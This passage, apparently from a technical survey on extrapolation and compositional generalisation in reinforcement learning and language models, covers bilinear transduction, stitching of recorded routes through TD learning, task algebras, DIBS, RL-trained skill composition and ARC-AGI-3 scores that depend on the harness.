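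This works only if a table of the answers has a rank of at most p. The table has a row for each difference and a column for each anchor, and each cell contains the answer for anchor plus difference. A rank of at most p means that every cell is a sum of p products, each multiplying a row number by a column number. With a rank of 1, three cells of a two-by-two block determine the fourth. For example, a quantity that doubles every 10 units, with a value of 2 at 10 and 4 at 20, gives a table of rank 1.

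| | Anchor 10 | Anchor 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Difference 10 | 4 | ? |

The missing cell is 4 × 4 / 2 = 8, which is the correct value at 30. The same calculation fails for stopping distances, which don't have rank 1. They are 10 metres at 10 m/s and 40 metres at 20 m/s, so it predicts 40 × 40 / 10 = 160 metres at 30 m/s, but the true distance is 90 metres. A quadratic needs rank 3, because (x′ + d)² = x′² + 2x′d + d² is a sum of three products.

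Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the test error under three conditions. The table must have a low rank, training must cover enough of it to determine the missing part, and the rows and columns of the known part must vary in p clearly different ways. A quadratic can meet these conditions in theory, but in their experiments the method extrapolated well on repeating functions and much less well on polynomials. They attribute the success to the symmetry of repeating functions, which gives the table a low rank. With a smooth curve, nearby rows are also almost alike over a short range, so small training errors can become large ones outside that range.

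The method can extrapolate beyond the training range by at most the width of that range. Training values between 10 and 20 differ by at most 10, so the method can extrapolate down to 0 and up to 30. Tests on simple functions confirmed that it stays accurate for about one width on either side.

The researchers also trained simulated robots to imitate expert demonstrations. In one task, a slider had to strike a ball so that it rolled to a target. The ball's mass was between 60 and 130 in training and between 5 and 15 in testing, and the policy received it as an input. The average final error was 0.149 with bilinear transduction, 0.469 with an ordinary network and 0.105 for the expert. When a robot arm had to push an object to goals on the other side of the table, the errors were 0.02 with bilinear transduction, 0.258 with an ordinary network and 0.012 for the expert. When the task was only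 to reach a goal, a linear model did as well as bilinear transduction. A version that kept the anchors and differences but replaced the product with an ordinary network had an error of 0.495 on the slider task, so rewriting the problem isn't enough without the low-rank assumption.

These policies learned from good examples, not by trial and error. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applies the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past experience. It relies on the same kind of conditions.

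Netanyahu and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting one example from another must give a meaningful result, which is easy for masses and positions but not for raw images. The method also assumes that a difference has the same kind of effect outside the trained range as inside it. On a wet road, a car's tyres may lose their grip at 25 m/s. Training data from 10 to 20 m/s would not include this change, so a prediction for 30 m/s based on an anchor of 20 and a difference of 10 would assume that the tyres still grip.

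## New combinations of steps and longer tasks

A robot may have practised every step of a task without ever doing all the steps in one episode. Suppose a warehouse has places A, B, C and D. From A, the robot can turn right to B or left to D. From B it can drive on to C, while D is a dead end. The robot's records contain many routes from A to B, from A to D and from B to C, but none from A to C. Its owner now asks it to go from A to C. The robot has started from A and driven to C before, but never in the same episode.

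### Why imitation may not join the two routes

Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions. Each training example consists of a state, the action taken there, and a goal, which is some state that the same episode reached later. The warehouse records give three kinds of example:

- at A with goal B, turn right;
- at A with goal D, turn left;
- at B with goal C, drive on.

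The rule "at A, turn right unless the goal is D" fits all the recorded routes, but so does "at A, turn left unless the goal is B". More recordings of the same routes only repeat the same examples.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning can find the correct turn at A because it estimates the value of an action from the immediate reward plus the agent's own discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose the reward for arriving at C is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Driving on from B reaches C, so it has a value of 1. Turning right at A leads to B, so it has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Turning left leads to the dead end and has a value of 0. This works only if the agent evaluates every recorded move with C as the goal, including moves from episodes that never went there. A Monte Carlo method, which learns only from what happened later in the same episode, would give both turns a value of 0, because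 no episode that passed through A reached C.

TD learning relies on an assumption that cloning doesn't build in: what can happen after B doesn't depend on how the robot got there.

*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes joining routes as combinatorial generalisation over pairs of states and goals. In training, the state and goal in each pair come from the same episode, collected by one policy. The test pairs come from a hypothetical policy that copies all the recorded actions pooled together, without being given a goal. On average, this pooled policy visits each state as often as the original policies do, but it can produce new pairs. In the warehouse, it sometimes turns right at A and then drives on from B, which produces the pair (A, C), and no data-collecting policy produces that pair. Cloning is therefore not guaranteed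 to succeed on the new pairs, even with unlimited data.

The same researchers found that a popular collection of maze recordings was a poor test of this ability, because most of its test pairs already appeared together in training. They made new recordings in which each policy stayed in its own region, then tested two cloning methods on travel between regions. Both performed poorly. Ten times as much data barely improved one of them, Decision Transformer, and adding layers had no effect.

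### Changing the goals in the data

Ghugare and colleagues address this by editing the goals. For an example with goal B, their procedure finds a state close to B in another recording and replaces B with a later state from that recording. "At A with goal B, turn right" can then become "at A with goal C, turn right". This improved the other cloning method, RvS, on five of six maze tasks. But the procedure needs a reliable measure of closeness. Two points on opposite sides of a thin wall have similar coordinates, and treating them as one place would produce routes that don't exist. Each edit also joins only two recordings, and a long journey may need more.

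*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) instead generates the new goals with a learned model. Given a state and an action, the model produces a state that the robot might reach later. TD training lets it connect recordings, so it can produce C as a possible future of turning right at A. The policy then trains on an equal mix of recorded and generated goals. The table shows average success rates in four mazes where the training routes were much shorter than the test routes.

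| Source of training goals | Average success |
|---|---|
| Recordings only | 31% |
| Also a model trained by Monte Carlo | 37% |
| Also a model trained by TD alone | 45% |
| Also goals joined by closeness, as in Ghugare and colleagues | 50% |
| Also a model trained by TD and Monte Carlo together (TD-Aug) | 79% |

TD alone did poorly partly because errors accumulate with distance. If the model predicts 500 steps ahead on average, TD training uses a recorded state for only one target in 500 and the model's own output for the rest. TD-Aug follows the recording for a random number of steps before it switches to the model's output. If it follows the recording for 50 steps on average, about one target in ten is a recorded state, and a 500-step prediction relies on a chain of around ten predictions instead of hundreds. In the largest maze, TD-Aug succeeded 54% of the time, while joining goals by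 closeness scored 3% and the other ways of choosing goals scored zero.

TD-Aug also helped a simulated robot arm with tasks such as moving several blocks. It raised average success from 13% to 52% when each recording contained just one step. Plain cloning reached 44% with longer recordings that contained several steps.

### Placing a waypoint near the goals beyond it

Another approach leaves the goals alone and changes how the policy represents them. If the policy receives similar numbers for B and C, and it turns right at A when the goal is B, it will probably turn right when the goal is C. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, encourage this with a method called BYOL-γ. An encoder φ turns each state into a list of numbers, and a predictor ψ tries to guess the encoding of a later state from the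 current one:

prediction loss = average of f(ψ(φ(s_t)), φ(s_{t+k}))

Here f measures the mismatch, and k is a random number of steps. In most of their experiments, k averages 100 if the recording is long enough. Training minimises

total loss = cloning loss + α × prediction loss,

where α sets the strength of the bias. The cloning loss also stops the encoder from giving every state the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but useless.

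No training example goes from A to C. But A's encoding has to predict B's, and B's has to predict C's, so B links A and C. Contrastive learning, a rival method, also brings states from the same recording together, but it pushes apart states from different recordings, including A and C, even though A leads to C.

Lawson and colleagues prove that, under restrictive conditions, their encodings approximate the successor representation. This is a table of how often an agent starting in one state will visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. One condition is that every move is as likely as its reverse, which is false in a warehouse with one-way aisles.

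BYOL-γ was tested on eight tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. Most are mazes for simulated walking robots, where the training routes span at most four cells and the test routes are longer.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Cloning with BYOL-γ | 35% |
| Cloning with a TD-trained representation | 32% |
| Cloning with a contrastive representation | 27% |
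| Cloning with one-step prediction | 26% |
| Plain cloning | 26% |

Predicting many steps ahead mattered, since one-step prediction was no better on average than plain cloning. The lead over plain cloning is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best result from four values of α in each environment, and plain cloning has no such setting to tune. The lead over the TD-trained representation is small, and that method did better in three of the four ant mazes. Every method succeeded less often as goals got farther away, and none reached the most distant goals in an additional giant maze.

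### Treating a distant goal like a waypoint

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, state the underlying assumption exactly. If w is a waypoint on the best route from s to g, then

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

The robot at A should take the same action whether its goal is B or C. Myers and colleagues call this planning invariance. As with mirror symmetry, different inputs call for the same action.

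An engineer can build it in with a network that estimates the distance d between states and always obeys the triangle inequality,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

The distance from A to B may differ from the distance back, so it can represent one-way aisles. Mathematicians call such a distance a quasimetric. The policy picks the action that leaves the shortest remaining distance.

Myers and colleagues prove that if such a policy is optimal for every start and goal less than some distance c apart, it is optimal for every start and goal. A goal less than 2c away has a waypoint less than c away, and the right action for the waypoint is also right for the goal. The policy is therefore optimal for distances up to 2c, and repeating the argument extends this to any distance. The theorem requires the policy to be optimal over short distances everywhere, so it doesn't cover parts of the warehouse that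 the robot has never visited.

Real networks lose some accuracy each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues write η for the fraction of success that remains after each doubling. Suppose the robot always reaches goals 10 metres away.

| Distance to goal | Success if η = 0.8 | Success if η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 80% | 50% |
| 40 m | 64% | 25% |
| 80 m | 51% | 13% |
| 320 m | 33% | 3% |

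In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a quasimetric network and about 0.5 for networks that used straight-line distance between encodings. Myers and colleagues also add up success over all distances and show that the total is infinite whenever η is at least 0.5. The total can be infinite even if the agent is almost certain to fail on any particular long journey, as the last column shows. On a simulated four-legged robot that trained with goals up to 10 metres away, every method's success rate fell at longer distances.

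### When the route changes what comes next

All these ways of joining routes fail if the robot's state at B depends on how it got there. Suppose the robot can get from A to B in 3 minutes through a wet loading bay or in 5 minutes along a dry aisle. The drive from B to C takes 5 minutes with dry wheels and 20 with wet ones. The loading bay is the faster route to B, but the whole trip to C takes 23 minutes that way and 10 minutes by the aisle. A robot going to C that picks the fastest route to B will therefore take the slower route overall.

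The engineer can fix this by adding wheel wetness to the state, which splits B into a wet state and a dry state. The robot can then combine a recorded trip from A to B with one from B to C only if the first ends in the same state where the second starts. If every recorded trip from A to B went through the loading bay and ended with wet wheels, but every recorded trip from B to C started with dry wheels, the robot can't combine them. It would have to guess how wet wheels behave between B and C, which is extrapolation over a physical factor.

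The theorem from Myers and colleagues is about reaching goals by the shortest distance. They also warn that a policy that is planning-invariant for some other reward may fail on long tasks even if it is optimal on short ones.

### Does a large network make TD learning unnecessary?

In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) point out that recorded routes rarely cross at exactly the same state outside small problems. A network therefore has to recognise similar states before TD learning can join routes, and perhaps a good enough network could join them without TD learning. The researchers tested this in a grid where an agent picks up boxes and places them on targets.

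In one test, the agent trained on tasks where some boxes were already on their targets, then had to move every box. Monte Carlo methods often did nearly as well as TD methods. One Monte Carlo method trained on tasks that required moving only three boxes and still performed well when it had to move four. Using a much larger network to estimate values narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method. The researchers conclude that network size matters more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo, and that the bias built into TD learning may be less necessary with large models.

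Their other test was closer to the warehouse example. The grid had four quarters, and in training the agent moved boxes from one quarter to an adjacent one. In the test, it had to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it could do in two stages like those it had trained on. With one box, a TD method was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With more boxes, only the TD method had any meaningful success, and its success rate fell to 0% with four boxes.

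The agent failed because the subgoals interact. It should have moved all the boxes to the middle quarter before moving any of them on, but it sometimes moved one on early, which spread the boxes over the grid in a way it had never seen. This problem grows quickly with the number of boxes. On a grid of 36 cells, with nine in each quarter, training that only leaves boxes in two adjacent quarters covers every position of one box, but only 74% of the arrangements of two boxes, 41% of three and 20% of four.

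Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested larger networks only on the first task, where every state was familiar and only its pairing with the goal was new. Their results therefore don't show that size can replace TD learning when the agent has to join two separate routes. Their agents also collected 500 million steps of their own experience, whereas most maze studies used fixed recordings. With fixed recordings, the evidence favours TD learning. TD-Aug was more than twice as successful as its Monte Carlo version, and Decision Transformer gained nothing from extra layers. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method that generates intermediate goals did well on several route-joining tasks, but HIQL, which learns values by TD, did better in some mazes. BYOL-γ is a partial exception, since it slightly beat a TD-trained representation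 without using TD learning.

The grid experiments also show that a true assumption can be unhelpful. Quasimetric networks did worse there than networks that used straight-line distance, which already obeys the triangle inequality. Quasimetric networks allow distances to differ by direction, but every trip in the grid takes as long one way as the other, so this flexibility gave the network more to learn and brought no benefit.

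### Combining tasks with logical operations

A robot that can fetch blue boxes and can fetch heavy boxes might be able to fetch a box that is both, without further training. A task algebra does this by combining the value functions of the tasks it has learned. The robot has to keep a separate value for each possible final box. In a simple example, an episode ends when the robot picks up a box, each step gives a reward of -0.1, and picking up the right kind of box gives a reward of 1.

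| Task | Blue heavy box, 5 steps away | Red heavy box, 1 step away | Blue light box, 2 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| Blue and heavy (smaller value) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Blue or heavy (larger value) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

For "blue and heavy", the robot takes the smaller value in each column, then chooses the box with the highest result, the blue heavy one. An ordinary value function would keep only the best value for each task, 0.8 for blue and 0.9 for heavy, and the combined task's value of 0.5 can't be calculated from those two numbers. For "not heavy", the robot adds its value for a task that rewards every box to its value for a task that rewards none, then subtracts its value for "heavy".

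These operations give exact answers because each value is the final reward minus the total step penalty on the way to the box, and that penalty is the same in every task. The tasks must therefore share the same dynamics and step penalties, and differ only in the reward for the final box. If the "blue" task also penalised the robot for crossing a painting area, the best route to a box could depend on the task, and the smaller of the two values might not match the return from any route.

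In this algebra, "and" describes a single box with two properties, so asking for one thing after another requires a language that can express order. One such language, SPECTRL, has four constructions: achieve a condition, keep a condition true throughout, do one task and then another, and do one task or another. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) uses SPECTRL for instructions such as "reach the first or the second checkpoint, then reach the goal, and avoid obstacles throughout". The system splits the instruction into short tasks of reaching one region while avoiding others, learns a policy for each task, and chains the policies.

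Chaining policies works only if each one ends in a state the next can handle. A robot might have to put a small box on a shelf and then a large box behind it. If the first policy leaves the small box in the way, the second one fails, even though both policies work well separately. Errors also add up. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a fifty-step task 36%.

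### Tasks that repeat a pattern

Some long tasks apply the same change again and again. To move a tower of blocks, a robot arm takes the top block from one stack and places it on another. For the next block, the first stack is one block lower and the second is one block higher. GenRL, an earlier method from Subramanian and colleagues' group, assumes that the policies for such tasks also change in a regular way. It learns a map from the policy for task i to the policy for task i + 1:

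π_{i+1} = κ_0 + κ_1 × π_i + κ_2 × π_i² + … + κ_m × π_i^m

Here π_i denotes the policy network's weights, and the formula applies to each weight separately, with its own coefficients κ. Given the first policy and the coefficients, GenRL can calculate the policy for any later task by applying the map repeatedly.

A good policy may change abruptly even when the tasks change smoothly. For example, as the starting point and the goal move to the right, the best route may switch from one checkpoint to another. GenRL therefore first splits the instruction into short pieces, then learns a separate map for each.

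To train the coefficients, GenRL calculated a policy for every training task, ran them all, and adjusted the coefficients to increase the total reward. Subramanian and colleagues found that this became unstable as they added training tasks, because the rewards from different tasks pulled the coefficients in conflicting directions. It also tied GenRL to one random-search algorithm, which often couldn't learn the harder robot-arm tasks at all. Their replacement, DIBS, separates the work into two stages:

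1. Train a "teacher" policy for each training task with any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm, and penalise it for having weights far from those of the previous teacher.
2. Fit the coefficients so that the calculated policies imitate the teachers' actions, using only states where the teachers are likely to be reliable.

The penalty matters because two networks can behave alike with different weights, and no simple map would then lead from one to the other. In a simulated drone task, DIBS solved 26 unseen tasks in its best run with the penalty and 3 without it. Across all the experiments, it solved 3.82 times as large a share of the training tasks as GenRL and 6.19 times as large a share of the unseen ones. A single policy that imitated all the teachers without a map did well on the training tasks but poorly on unseen ones, so assuming a regular pattern helped DIBS on unseen tasks.

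DIBS still needs a good teacher for every training task, and its tests covered only interpolation along an ordinal factor, the easiest kind of test. Training always included the first and last tasks of each family, so every unseen task lay between two training tasks. DIBS could in principle apply its map beyond the last training task, but small errors would compound. Suppose a weight should stay constant and the learned map multiplies it by 1.02 each time. After 10 further tasks the weight is 22% too large, and after 50 it is 2.7 times its proper size. This kind of drift can be detected within the trained range by comparison with the teachers, but there are no teachers beyond that range.

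## Pretrained language models as a general-purpose alternative

Beyond its last training task, DIBS can rely only on the pattern its designers assumed. A large language model has much more to draw on, because before any reinforcement learning it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. This stage is called pretraining, and following it with reinforcement learning is the best candidate so far for the general-purpose method that Kirk and colleagues thought unlikely in 2021.

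### How pretraining favours some rules over others

A pretrained model already gives every possible answer a probability, and reinforcement learning adjusts these probabilities. Many training methods include a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

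Suppose a model works out the braking force in words, and training covers only the L-shaped set of friction and gravity values. At first, the model multiplies friction by gravity in 60% of its answers, adds them and subtracts 1 in 3%, and makes a mistake in the other 37%. The product and the sum earn the same reward in every training context, so training leaves the ratio between them at 20 to 1. Once training has removed the mistakes, the model uses the product about 95% of the time. It will probably use the product as often when friction and gravity are both 0.5, where the two rules give different forces.

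The model prefers the product because its pretraining text includes physics textbooks, which multiply friction by gravity. It can therefore use knowledge from outside the episodes, as a physicist would. But the engineer has to name the factors in the description, because labels like "input 1" and "input 2" don't connect them to the textbooks.

Pretraining also affects which rules reinforcement learning can discover. A common procedure samples several answers to each problem and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. With 16 samples per problem, a model that is right 5% of the time gets at least one correct answer on 56% of problems, while a model that is right 0.1% of the time gets one on only 1.6%.

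### Combining functions the model already knows

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything new or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) studied this with 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by rotating it or removing repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model couldn't know from pretraining what they did.

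The experiment had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned each function separately. The researchers showed it the definitions, collected its correct solutions, and trained it on those solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, they split the functions into two groups, trained the model on functions from one group, and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. The model therefore knew every function in the test but had never practised combining them.

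The researchers compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which is supervised training on the model's own correct solutions. The table shows accuracy on the held-out functions.

| Second-stage training | Two functions combined | Three functions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
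| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on four functions from 1% to 15%. Supervised training on the same pairs achieved little, as did reinforcement learning on single functions, so both the method and the data mattered. When the other models made errors, they mostly ignored one of the functions or misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the most common error was applying a single function wrongly.

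On combinations of five functions, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the original model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with around a thousand. If reinforcement learning only made existing answers more likely, the lead should have shrunk as the models got more attempts.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model had learned Countdown's basic steps but had practised combinations only on strings. Its accuracy with three numbers was 35%, compared with about 17% without the practice on strings. A model that had practised on strings but had never learned Countdown's basic steps failed completely.

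This is extrapolation over the number of functions, but accuracy drops quickly. If errors were independent, 64% accuracy on pairs would correspond to 80% per function, which would give 51% for three functions and 41% for four. The measured figures were 27% and 15%. This may be partly because some functions lengthen the string, so later steps have more letters to process. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), the best method reached about 50% accuracy on chains of four string functions with all the functions and 61% with only those that keep the length the same, which fits this explanation.

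### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion using mathematics problems. They created matched training and test sets with 40 problem generators, then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is similar in size to the Llama model, on 1,000 problems at a time. Their main experiments compare the model before and after this training, with no supervised alternative. They used three kinds of test.

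In the first, the researchers trained the model on difficulty levels 1 and 2 and tested it on harder versions of the same problems. In a family of logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 points at the trained levels and by 53 points at harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training on harder problems didn't always help with even harder ones. After training on greatest common divisors up to level 4, the model solved only 3% of problems at level 5.

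The second kind required the model to combine two skills it had practised separately. For example, it might train on finding common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, and then have to find the common divisor of two polynomials. The separate skills improved a lot, in one case by nearly 70 points from 13%. Performance on combined problems usually improved by about 6 points at most, and it did not improve at all on common divisors of polynomials.

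The third required a new strategy. In training, the model could solve a polynomial by testing a list of possible roots. The test polynomials looked similar but needed a clever substitution. Accuracy on such problems usually stayed near zero. The original model already solved 70% of the test problems on finding the rank of a matrix, but reinforcement learning lowered this by 30 percentage points because it favored a familiar method over one that worked.

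Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models in OMEGA rarely combined what they had learned because training never rewarded them for doing so. This is plausible, since their own model also failed to combine functions after training on single ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation more directly with operations on data structures, such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Some models were trained on single operations and others on sequences, for the same number of steps. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths up to 30. Training on single operations helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved performance on both. Models trained by supervised learning on worked solutions did well on problems of the trained size but much worse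 on larger ones. Performance fell less with reinforcement learning.

Ordinary mathematics problems show a similar effect. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the other. When training included these pairs, accuracy on chains of three problems rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

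But practice with chains may not help much on OMEGA's combined problems, which are harder. Sun et al. deliberately chose pairs of skills that a model can't simply apply one after the other. He et al. found a similar difficulty with tasks that split into branches whose results the model had to merge at the end. After training on single operations, accuracy was near zero on larger problems, and even after training on complete tasks, it fell steeply as the problems grew.

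The arrangement of the steps matters even when their number stays the same. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained with reinforcement learning on Countdown generalised to problems with more numbers and to unfamiliar arrangements of the calculation, but still had trouble with calculations nested on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to a before it has worked out the bracket.

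All these models are small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what the largest models can do. The more useful result is that models learn to combine skills much more reliably when training rewards combinations than when they are trained on each skill alone.

### Whether reinforcement learning needs examples to start from

*Select and Improve* (2026) describes one of its results as "in tension" with the string experiments. A model had to solve chains of three to five algebra problems, in which each problem after the first used the previous answer. Reinforcement learning improved performance substantially if the earlier supervised training had included chains of two problems. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem on its own.

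The two findings may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues rewarded pairs, which a model sometimes gets right by luck. A model that has never seen a chain will rarely finish one with three to five parts, so it has almost no successes to learn from. *Compositional Self-Improvement* supports this. On chains of four string functions, accuracy stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone. A supervised warm-up on combined functions brought accuracy to 40% with all the functions, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 50%.

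Llama's pretraining complicates the string experiments. The functions were new to the model, but programs with nested functions presumably weren't, so pretraining may have supplied the general idea of combining them. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* removes this uncertainty by training a model from scratch on known data made up of chains of simple symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved quickly at first and then levelled off. This is better evidence that rewards can build procedures that pretraining did not supply ready-made, though only in a small artificial setting.

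### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests much larger models on something closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. It is the ARC Prize Foundation's collection of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the agent gets no instructions or stated objective, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels of a game combine the mechanics of earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official tests, and 55 private ones for a competition.

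The score depends on how many levels the agent completes and how many actions it needs. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. Level l has a weight of l, and a completed level earns its weight multiplied by

(human actions / agent's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. The total, as a share of all the weights, can't exceed the share for the levels completed. In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first level, with three times as many actions as a human, scores 1/21 × 1/9, or about 0.5%. An agent that completes all six with twice as many actions scores 25%.

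When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's figures as revised in April. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two much higher scores for a new OpenAI model on the semi-private games. Each score came from a different harness, the software that passes observations to the model, carries out its actions and decides what it remembers between turns. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed.

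These are the best results for each harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. The table shows all the settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Comparisons with older models have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a large improvement in a short time, and it overturns any argument that relied on the March scores.

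### Assumptions supplied outside the model

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the surrounding software preserved.

The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. Neither gives the model hints about a particular game, but the Provider Adapter builds in the assumption that earlier reasoning will remain useful. This suits games whose levels reuse earlier mechanics. It could hurt performance in a game that changed its rules halfway through without notice, because the model would carry forward conclusions that were no longer true.

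OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features also helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI designed these features for its own models, so those models may be unused to losing their reasoning between turns. If so, the Standard harness partly measures how well a model copes with an unusual kind of memory. ARC Prize values this harness as a consistent way to compare different companies' models, and believes that a future general intelligence should succeed under its conditions too. It plans to report results from both harnesses. Both scores are informative, but the 99.9% score measures a model together with its software.

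A harness can also make extrapolation easier by changing what the model has to process. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short documents and tested it on documents 2 to 64 times as long. In their preferred harness, the full document stays outside the model. The model writes a program that divides the text and passes each piece to a fresh copy of the model. Each copy receives a short, familiar kind of input, even when the document is far longer than any in training.

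Without a harness, the model often scored higher in training than with one, but improved much less on long documents. With the harness, scores on long documents closely followed training scores. The approach also transferred between tasks that needed the same procedure, for example from classifying questions to identifying spam. A simpler harness, in which the model could write programs but not call copies of itself, worked well when a program could solve the whole task, but poorly when each piece needed judgement.

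This assumption, that the long task divides into short ones the model can already do, also lets a warehouse planner show its policy only the five nearest boxes. It fails if the parts depend on each other in ways the division hides. For example, a clause on page 2 of a contract may change the meaning of a word on page 90, and a copy of the model that reads only page 90 will miss the change. Large models still need targeted assumptions here, but an engineer can now add one in ordinary software without redesigning the network.

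### What the games can't show about extrapolation

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can explore, so it doesn't have to guess the rules from training alone. If a whole game counts as one episode, this is zero-shot generalisation, because the model's weights don't change during the game. If each level counts as an episode, the agent begins every level after the first with experience of the same game. Either way, the test is more like working out friction from the first few steps than choosing the right braking force at once.

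Astra explores efficiently. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. But a wasted move in these games lowers the score only slightly, while a robot on a wet floor may fall during its first experiment. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

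It is also unclear how new the games are to Astra. The organisers don't publish the semi-private games, so Astra probably didn't train on exact copies. But it could have trained on the public games, or on thousands of others with similar mechanics, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough to rule this out. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the score whether Astra handled mechanics absent from its training or only new combinations of familiar ones.

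### A broad prior, or interpolation on a larger scale

These results may mean that pretraining provides a prior broad enough for most problems people meet. This interpretation fits the argument that real problems tend to have simple structure, and Sutton's case for general methods. A model trained on text about physics, games and programs can make useful predictions in situations it was not designed for. The transfer from strings to Countdown and the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores support this interpretation.

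Another possibility is that scale has made the training data so varied that most test problems now require only interpolation, and that the models are no better than before at problems outside the data. Several of the controlled experiments suggest this. Models combined skills reliably only after some training with combinations, much as Redhardt and colleagues' networks needed training tasks that linked the modules. The models also rarely found new strategies, and they could not solve Countdown without its basic steps.

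Which reading is right matters only when deployment contexts resemble nothing in the pretraining data. Otherwise, an engineer can expect the model to do well. The interpolation reading fits the failures better, but it is too strong if it means that these models never succeed outside their training range. The model with fully known pretraining data solved problems it could rarely solve before, and the string model handled twice as many functions as it had practised combining.

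A pretrained model is therefore a plausible general-purpose method for problems in text, code and simple games, especially when it can explore safely. Pretraining is itself a bias, so it doesn't contradict the theorem that no method is best on every problem. Nobody can state this bias precisely, which makes it difficult to say where it will hurt performance, as Kirk and colleagues asked.

The evidence doesn't cover motor control with friction or mass outside the trained range. Pretraining can't supply the values for one robot's worn motor, because no document records them, but it may supply the right kind of rule. An engineer could ask a language model how stopping distance depends on speed and friction, check the formula against the robot's own data, and give the result to a small controller as an input. The robot would still need a targeted assumption, but the language model would be the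 source of it.

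## Testing whether an assumption helps or hinders

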